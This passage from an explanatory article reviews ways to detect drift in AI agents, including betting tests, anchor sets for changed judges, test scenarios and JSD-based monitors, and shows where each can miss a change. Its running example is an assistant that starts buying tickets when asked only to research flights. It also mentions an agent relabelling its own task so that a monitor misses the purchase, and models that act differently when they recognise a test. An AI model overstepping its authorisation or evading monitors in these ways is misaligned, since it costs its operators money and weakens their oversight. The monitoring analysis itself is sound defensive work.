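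Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how the two models' scores differ. It sets each bet before the next scores arrive, so the bet cannot depend on them. The tolerance ε is how much change the operator will accept. With ε = 0, any lasting difference that the network can learn will eventually trigger the alarm, even if it is too small to matter.

The researchers trained away the safety behaviour of three open-weight models and tested whether the audit detected a rise in the toxicity of their answers. For Llama 3 8B, it detected the change even in the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of tests, using up to 2,000 samples per test. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% through 4,000 samples. In another test, they set the tolerance to the difference produced by changing only the sampling settings. The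 travel assistant's operator could likewise set it to the difference produced by switching between two equally clear wordings of a request.

Richter and colleagues note that their test can miss very isolated changes. If the assistant started buying tickets only when a request involved one particular airline, and few test requests did, the overall booking rate would hardly change. The method also needs a scoring function that captures the behaviour in question, and that function may change too.

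### A changed agent or a changed judge

Some outcomes can be checked directly in the log, such as whether the company card was charged. Others require judgement, such as whether a report recommends a flight or commits the employee to it. An operator with thousands of reports will probably use another language model to label them. If the provider updates the labelling model, the share of reports labelled "booking" can change even when the assistant's behaviour has not.

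Li's solution is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items that people have scored once. The current judge repeatedly rescores them. A decline in the product cannot affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge has changed. For the travel assistant, the anchors could be 200 old reports labelled by employees.

Li runs two betting tests side by side, one on the product's scores and one on the anchors. If the product's scores trigger an alarm, the system waits for a set number of further items. If the anchors also trigger an alarm before or during this wait, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, it is that the product changed.

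The experiments used summaries and chatbot replies that people had scored. Each stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the 300th, and the judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, rescoring the anchors revealed the change in all 60 streams of replies and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Attribution was easy here because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the product monitor was set to detect only falling scores.

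A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores, which could make a healthy product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 57 of 60 streams of replies and all 60 streams of summaries. But the anchors have to detect a change faster than the product monitor does. In a simulated change with only 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams of replies.

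The main result for the strict prompt, 110 correct verdicts out of 120, includes 60 streams in which the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict there because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable, but that verdict leaves the product's decline unreported. An operator who gets it should repair the judge and then retest the product, rather than assume that the change in the judge fully explains the alarm.

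The method also assumes that the human labels stay correct. If the company decides in May that a free seat hold counts as booking, the March labels are out of date, and a judge that follows the new policy will appear to have drifted. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The anchor test also pools all subjects, so it has less power to detect a judge that has changed only on, say, hotel reports.

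Li treats the baseline gap as exact because the judge's original scores are stored, but a judge may score the same report differently on a second call. If repeated scores for a report have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 200 anchors has an error of about 0.007. That is small compared with the shifts of up to 0.07 that Gemini 3.5 Flash produced, but a betting test that runs long enough could still raise an alarm because of it. Scoring each anchor several times at the start would reduce the error, and a tolerance like Richter and colleagues' would keep the remaining error from triggering an alarm.

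Researchers who use language models to label texts face the same problem. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that changes in the wording of a category, the prompt or the choice of model could shift labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. They argue that a labelling model should meet the standards that social scientists set for human coders, including measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa:

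κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An operator could rerun the labelling model on an *audit set* of hand-labelled reports after every update and compare its labels with the human ones. Kappa is more informative than plain agreement when one label is rare. If 5% of reports describe bookings, a model that never uses the label "booking" agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

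Kappa can stay nearly steady even when the labelling model's errors change. Suppose an audit set of 200 reports contains 20 bookings. In March the model finds all 20 but also labels 6 other reports as bookings. In June it misses 6 of the 20 and adds none. Agreement is 97% both times, and kappa falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. But the share of reports labelled "booking" falls from 13% to 7%, which in live reports would look like a large change in the assistant. The operator should therefore track the direction of the errors as well as agreement.

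For an occasional comparison, it is simpler to keep every transcript and have the June judge label the March and June runs together. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel when the same judge scores both versions. This holds if the assistant has not changed, since the expected difference is then zero whatever the errors, but only partly if it has. With a judge that recognises 77% of bookings and never labels anything else as a booking, a true rise from 0% to 20% would appear as a rise from 0% to about 15%.

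### Test scenarios for one word

To test "research", the operator could collect 40 real flight requests made before any suspected shift and remove personal details. Each request becomes a scenario in a copy of the system with saved fares, working tools and a payment page that charges nobody. The assistant runs each scenario five times with the instruction "research flights" and five times with the reference instruction, "list flights".

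The operator should also include *control words* whose interpretation has no known reason to change, such as "summarise" for a hotel policy or "translate" for an itinerary. For these words, the operator could measure the share of runs in which the assistant does something nobody asked for, such as emailing the result. The copy of the system must make such actions possible, because otherwise the share could not change and the comparison would be useless. The operator should choose the control words before seeing any results.

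| What changes between March and June | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Bookings rise under "research" but not "list", and control words stay stable | The interpretation of "research" has shifted |
| Bookings rise under both "research" and "list", and control words stay stable | The assistant books more flights in general |
| Unrequested actions also rise under control words | The assistant does more than asked in general |
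| Old transcripts get new labels | The judge has changed |
| Bookings under "research" rise only when the June memory is loaded | Accumulated memory has changed the interpretation |

Before relying on the scenarios, the operator should run the whole set twice with nothing changed, as in Kaplan's null comparison. They should also deliberately create a shift by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that research includes buying the cheapest suitable ticket. If the booking rate doesn't rise, something in the test setup is probably preventing bookings, and an unchanged rate in June wouldn't show that the agent's interpretation had stayed the same.

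The number of scenarios limits what the test can find. Let n be the number of scenarios, k the number of runs of each per month, p the typical booking rate, and τ the standard deviation of the true change from one scenario to another. The standard error of the average change is roughly

√[(τ² + 2p(1 − p) / k) / n]

With 40 scenarios, five runs of each, p = 10% and τ = 10 points, the standard error is 3.4 points and the smallest detectable change is about 9.5 points. Doubling the runs per scenario lowers the smallest detectable change to 7.4 points, while doubling the number of scenarios, which adds the same number of runs, lowers it to 6.7. Subtracting the change under "list" adds little noise if the assistant almost never books under that instruction. If it books in 1% of those runs, the smallest detectable change rises from 9.5 to 9.9 points.

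Between these larger comparisons, the operator could run a few scenarios each day and update a betting test. They should draw the scenarios at random, with repeats allowed, so that every run has the same expected booking rate if nothing has changed. If they always began with the scenarios most likely to end in a booking, the stake could reach the alarm level in the first few runs.

### What the scenarios can miss

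Each scenario normally starts from a clean copy of the assistant, but the assistant in use may have weeks of notes, a half-full context window and messages from other agents. Loading its current memory into the copy helps, but leaves out the conversation in progress. A more realistic test would copy live sessions at random moments, add a saved request to each copy and compare the results with those from a clean start.

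Artificial history is a poor substitute for real history. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt as if Qwen had written the answers itself, and its self-interest score moved by less than one point. The exchanges did, however, lead the model to use up its whole token budget without answering on 55 of 790 questions. Geng and colleagues found that debates and reading could change other models' behaviour considerably, so a test with one kind of history is weak evidence about the effect of another. How the operator counts unfinished runs also matters. An assistant that deliberates until it runs out of tokens makes no booking, so counting such runs as "no booking" would make it look more cautious than it is.

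The assistant may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Two language models rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests shifted at least as much as answers to the others, so recognition probably does not explain those results. But the changes in that study were side effects of training, and Kaplan did not test a model that hides a change on purpose. Kaplan also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model behaved well in chat-style tests but misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Asking the assistant whether it would buy a ticket therefore cannot replace testing it with a payment page.

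Real requests and realistic websites make a test harder to recognise. The operator can also compare test results with the assistant's ordinary work. If the assistant makes a booking in 2% of test runs but 20% of similar live tasks, the tests don't reflect its live behaviour. The assistant may recognise the test, the live tasks may have more accumulated context, or the requests may differ. A stable test score would then be weak evidence that the assistant still interprets "research" as it did in March.

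## Monitors that compare actions with the instruction word

A monitor uses the travel assistant's live log, whereas test scenarios sample its behaviour at intervals in a copy of the system. The monitor groups the assistant's actions by the instruction word that led to them and compares each group with what the company expects from that word. Nomotic's semantic drift detector, the source of the flight example, works this way.

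The detector is a vendor's design, and no published test appears to measure how well it finds real shifts. On its code page, Nomotic reports more than 4,000 software tests and a decision time of under a millisecond, but no detection accuracy or false-alarm rate. Software tests check that a program computes what its developers intended, so the detector could pass them all and still miss a shift that matters.

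### How the detector scores "research"

The company first sets an expected pattern for each word. In Nomotic's example, "research" should lead to 90% reads and 10% queries, with 70% of actions aimed at a search service and 30% at reviews. As the agent works, the detector files each action under a word and builds up the observed shares. It then computes the JSD, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, once for actions and once for targets:

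score = 0.6 × JSD(actions) + 0.4 × JSD(targets)

Nomotic gives actions more weight on the premise that a change in what the agent does matters more than a change in where it does it. A score below 0.05 counts as "none", 0.05 to 0.15 as "low", 0.15 to 0.35 as "moderate", 0.35 to 0.60 as "high", and above 0.60 as "critical".

Suppose that by June the assistant's actions under "research" are 60% reads, 10% queries and 30% bookings. The average of the expected and observed patterns is 75% reads, 10% queries and 15% bookings, and the entropies give

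JSD = 1.054 − (0.469 + 1.295) / 2 = 0.172 bits

If the targets have not changed, the score is 0.6 × 0.172, or about 0.10, which is "low". Nomotic's list of severity levels describes "low" as "Within normal variation" and prescribes only logging. No one would receive an alert, even though the assistant would be buying tickets in almost a third of its steps. In Nomotic's own example of semantic drift, "research" goes from 95% reads and 5% queries to 60% reads, 30% writes and 10% queries. That change scores 0.11, which is also "low".

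The next table shows how the score rises as bookings replace reads, with queries fixed at 10% and targets unchanged.

| Bookings as a share of actions | JSD of actions | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.003 | none |
| 15% | 0.080 | 0.048 | none |
| 30% | 0.172 | 0.103 | low |
| 45% | 0.280 | 0.168 | moderate |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.540 | high |

The score becomes "moderate" only when bookings reach about 41% of actions. If the targets don't change, the score cannot exceed 0.60, so it becomes "critical" only if every action is of a type that the expected pattern excludes.

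The result improves if the log lists the payment service as a separate target. When 30% of actions go to that service and the rest are split as before, the JSD of the targets is also about 0.17. The combined score is then 0.17, or "moderate".

An operator should also test the software on a pair of distributions whose JSD is known, because some libraries return the square root of the JSD under nearly the same name. In this example the square root is 0.41, and using it by mistake would raise the score from 0.10 to 0.25 and change the rating from "low" to "moderate".

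The bands have no stated basis and vary within Nomotic's documentation. *Behavioral Fingerprints* describes any JSD up to 0.2 as a close match with the baseline, while *Bidirectional Drift Detection* puts the same range in the "low" band.

Scoring each word separately can reveal changes that scoring the agent as a whole misses. Suppose half the assistant's actions fall under "research" and half under "book". In March, writes make up 0% of the "research" actions and 60% of the "book" actions. In June, they make up 30% of each. The overall share of writes is 30% in both months, so only the separate scores show the change. The two methods give the same result for an agent that works under a single word.

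### What an unchanged agent scores

An agent that still follows the expected pattern will not match it exactly in a small sample, and JSD cannot be negative, so its average score is above zero. Let pᵢ be the expected share of action type i, and p̂ᵢ its share among n logged actions. For small differences,

JSD ≈ (1 / (8 ln 2)) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

If the actions are independent, each squared difference averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. Dividing by pᵢ and adding up over k action types gives (k − 1)/n, so

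average JSD with no change ≈ (k − 1) / (8 n ln 2) bits

With five action types and 20 actions, this is 0.036, almost three quarters of the detector's lowest threshold. Twenty actions is realistic because Nomotic's default window holds the last 100 actions, and "research" may account for only a fifth of them.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derived the full distribution of these chance scores for monitoring credit-risk models. When both distributions come from samples, of sizes m and n, and JSD is in natural units, the scores follow a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n)/8. For ten categories and two samples of 500, their simulations gave an average of 0.0023. Their formula predicts twice that for two samples, but the same value for one sample and a fixed reference, which suggests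 that they held one distribution fixed.

Their result also shows that if an unchanged agent has five types of action and five types of target, and the two vary independently, about a fifth of its 20-action windows would score above the 0.05 threshold.

k counts only types with an expected share above zero. If the expected pattern is 90% reads and 10% queries, k is 2 and the average chance score for actions is only 0.009. An agent that followed this pattern would never book, so a booking is not noise. But a company that writes down two round numbers has probably left out some of the assistant's normal actions, such as saving a note, and these will raise the score every month. The operator can avoid this by using the March log as the reference. With 20 actions from each month and five types, this doubles the average chance score from 0.036 to 0.072, so the March log should be much longer than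 the June window.

Nomotic's *Behavioral Invariants*, which describes rules a company can set, suggests requiring that the fidelity of "research" (1 minus the score) stay above 0.85 across any ten actions. The June pattern of 30% bookings has a fidelity of 0.90, so it satisfies this rule. Ten actions is also such a small sample that, with five action types, chance alone produces an average JSD of about 0.07.

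These formulas are only approximate for such short windows. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected observations in every category, but 20 actions over five types give only four each, even when spread evenly. They suggest merging categories or using a permutation test when counts are low. Merging is risky here because combining bookings with other writes would remove the distinction the operator cares about. A better option is to draw 20 actions at random from the reference pattern several thousand times, score each draw, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of draws exceed. Each window size needs its own threshold.

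Actions from the same task are not independent either. For example, an assistant comparing fares may read twelve pages in a row. If each task has b actions, and the correlation between actions in the same task is ρ, the chance score grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (b − 1)ρ. With ten actions per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 100 actions carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The operator should therefore randomly draw whole tasks from the March log rather than single actions.

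Repeated runs of the same agent can differ a lot. *AgentMark* (2026), a study of watermarks for agents, measured how much the probabilities of an agent's possible next actions varied across three runs of the same tasks. For DeepSeek-Chat on a tool-use benchmark, the JSD was about 0.07 at the first step and 0.18 over whole tasks. For Gemini 2.0 Flash in a simulated household, it was 0.08 and 0.46. The runs diverged because an early difference led to different situations later. These figures compare single tasks, and much of the variation would average out in a monitor that pools many tasks. Even so, runs of an unchanged agent differed more over whole tasks than the assistant's March and June patterns do.

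A low score can also rest on strong evidence. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, calculated how many independent observations suffice to decide which of two known distributions produced them, with an error rate of at most ε:

n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (JSD × ln 2)

For a JSD of 0.172 and an error rate of 5%, 26 actions are enough to establish a shift. The assistant's log could therefore contain enough evidence within a day or two, while the detector still classified the shift as normal variation. An operator needs to know both the size of the change and the probability that it would occur by chance, and the severity bands give only a rough indication of the size.

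### Action types that hide the difference

Nomotic's *Behavioral Fingerprints* lists read, write, query and delete as typical action types. Under these labels, saving a list of flights and paying for one are both writes. If writes made up 10% of the assistant's actions in both March and June, the score would be zero even if the March writes were all notes and the June writes were all purchases.

Labeling actions by their consequences solves this problem. Nomotic has a separate list of 84 standard action names that distinguishes "reserve", "charge" and "purchase" from "read" and "query". All 84 are too many for a short window, though. If all of them occurred regularly, chance alone would produce an average score of 0.15 over 100 actions, about as high as the score from the actual shift. Five or six types are enough for the assistant: read, query, save, send, hold a seat and purchase.

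Targets have the opposite problem, because a log may record every website separately. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015), a study of word frequencies, found that the chance score for two samples from the same source is proportional to the number of distinct symbols divided by the sample size. In ordinary text, new words keep appearing as the sample grows, so the chance score falls slowly. New sites would likewise keep appearing in the log of an assistant that opens a different hotel's site for every trip. Grouping sites into types, such as search, reviews and payment, keeps the number of targets fixed.

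### Actions filed under the wrong word

The detector must link each action to the word that led to it. Nomotic's software checks for an explicit label first, then a task description, then a goal, and marks the action "untagged" if it finds none. A description such as "Research flights and book a hotel" contains two instruction words, so a purchase made under it could be linked to either.

Filing actions under the wrong instruction word can cause a false alarm. If 16% of the actions filed under "research" are really bookings made under "book", an assistant that has not changed will score 0.05. Misfiling can also hide a real shift. Suppose the assistant writes its own task descriptions and changes "Research flights for Ana" to "Book flight for Ana" before buying a ticket. The purchase is then filed under "book", so the actions under "research" are still 90% reads and the score for "research"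 stays at zero.

A language model could read the log and assign each action to a word, but its assignments would need checking. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that overstepped their permissions during tasks with several tool calls, and had three language models label each agent's first violation. The models' agreement on the reason for the failure had a kappa of 0.085, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Assigning an action to a word may be easier than explaining a violation, but both require inferring an agent's reasons from a record of its actions.

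The safest label is the instruction the company sent, saved before the agent starts work. The operator can have two people tag a sample of 200 actions by hand to measure how often the software's tags differ from theirs, and can also track the share of actions left untagged. When an instruction contains several words, the log alone is not enough to separate their effects. The operator can separate them by running saved requests with "research" and with "list", because this test lets the operator choose the word.

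Even when the labels are correct, the task mix may have changed, so the operator still has to compare scores within each type of task. Nomotic's *Drift Causal Analysis* describes a tool that suggests a cause for each alert, partly by looking for configuration changes in the preceding hour. If the shift came from memory that accumulated over weeks, this search would find no configuration change. *Drift Causal Analysis* also lists a "typical confidence" of 0.40 for a change in workload, 0.60 for a gradual change in meaning and 0.85 for a model update, but gives no data to support these numbers.

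### Averages that hide one word

Nomotic's overall score for semantic drift is an average across words, weighted by the number of actions under each. Suppose "research" accounts for 50 of 1,000 actions and every one of them is now a booking, which gives the word a score of 0.60. If the other words average 0.01, the overall score is

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.04

and the band is "none". The software can then combine this figure with scores for the agent's actions, targets, timing and approval record, which dilutes it again.

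The operator should set an alarm for each word and correct for the number of words tested. Nomotic supports rules for single words, like the fidelity rule for "research". But its *Behavioral Contracts*, the document a company uses to set expectations for an agent, has only one general limit for semantic drift as a whole.

Averaging over time has a similar effect. Nomotic does not specify when old actions drop out of the record for a word. If none do, and the assistant took 1,000 actions in the expected pattern before 200 in the new one, bookings are 5% of the total and the score is 0.015. Using only a window of recent actions avoids this but makes the score noisier.

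### Harmless and costly actions

JSD depends only on each action type's share of all actions. If 30% of all actions change from reads to free seat holds, the JSD is 0.172, the same as if they had changed to purchases. One unauthorised purchase in 100 actions gives a JSD of 0.003, however much the ticket cost.

A rule that raises an alarm at the first purchase under "research" needs no statistics and would catch the shift on its first day. For less serious actions, the operator can assign each type a cost cᵢ and track the change in average cost per action, where qᵢ is the observed share:

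Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) cᵢ

If reads and queries have a weight of 0, a seat hold 1 and a purchase 50, a 30% share of seat holds raises the average weight by 0.3 and a 30% share of purchases raises it by 15. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) also records a risk value for each of an agent's tools, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the agent's current actions and its actions when it was approved. It proves that this divergence can grow while the agent never takes a forbidden action, so a list of prohibitions cannot replace the comparison. It illustrates the proof with a 300-step simulation using six invented tools, which does not show how the measure would perform on a real agent.

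One of Nomotic's example rules requires the ratio of writes to reads to stay below 0.3. If bookings count as writes, the June ratio under "research" is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so this rule would fire on the shift that the semantic score rates as "low".

### Broader indices of agent stability

Other proposals score an agent as a whole. Abhishek Rath's Agent Stability Index, introduced in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures in four groups: consistency of responses (30% of the score), use of tools (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries such as output length and error types (20%). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

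None of the 12 measures isolates a word. The closest compares how often the agent uses each tool in different periods. An operator could compute it from "research" tasks alone, which would make it similar to Nomotic's action score. This measure makes up a third of the tool group, or about 8% of the index. If the assistant's choice of tools changed completely and every other measure stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.92. If all three tool measures fell to zero, the index would be 0.75, which is not below the threshold.

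All of Rath's results come from a simulation of 847 workflows. Rath generated the correct answers from the simulation's own settings and projected that task success would fall from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones. The paper's discussion of limitations refers to data from financial services and to systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the methods section describes only simulated versions. The figures therefore follow from assumptions about how agents drift and are not evidence of how often real agents drift. The finding that adding examples from the baseline period to the prompt reduces drift by 70% also follows from these assumptions.

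Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, tested a related score in 1,980 sessions with seven actual models. The score combines how far an agent falls short of its written rules with the JSD between its expected and observed actions. Agents with the rules and a recovery mechanism kept their drift below 0.27, and the software detected between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session that went unnoticed without it. That comparison favours the software, since a system without the checks has few ways to detect a violation. Neither result shows how often the JSD part alone would raise a false alarm, and the score covers the whole agent, not each instruction word separately.

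Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, need no expected pattern. They measure how strongly each message in an exchange influences the next. If S is the message one side receives, A its reply and S′ the next message it receives, the contribution of the reply is

I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

which is the share of the remaining uncertainty about S′ that A resolves once S is known. In conversations between people and models and between two models, replacing each reply with one from another turn reduced the measured contribution by 87% to 92%, depending on how they chose the replacement. The measure therefore responds to whether a reply belongs where it stands.

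It would probably miss the travel assistant's shift. An assistant that consistently books flights when told to research them still produces replies that fit the request and shape what the employee writes next. Hafez and colleagues distinguish this kind of drift from a change in meaning, and note that a system can stay coherent while doing the wrong task. They state that they have not validated a detector, and their data contain no labelled changes.

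Their treatment of short records would improve a monitor like Nomotic's. They could measure the model's contribution in only 25 of the 58 conversations between a person and a model, and they classed the others as inconclusive instead of low. If the assistant has acted on "escalate" five times in a month, a monitor should likewise report too little data, because a score of "none" would suggest that someone had checked the word and found it stable.
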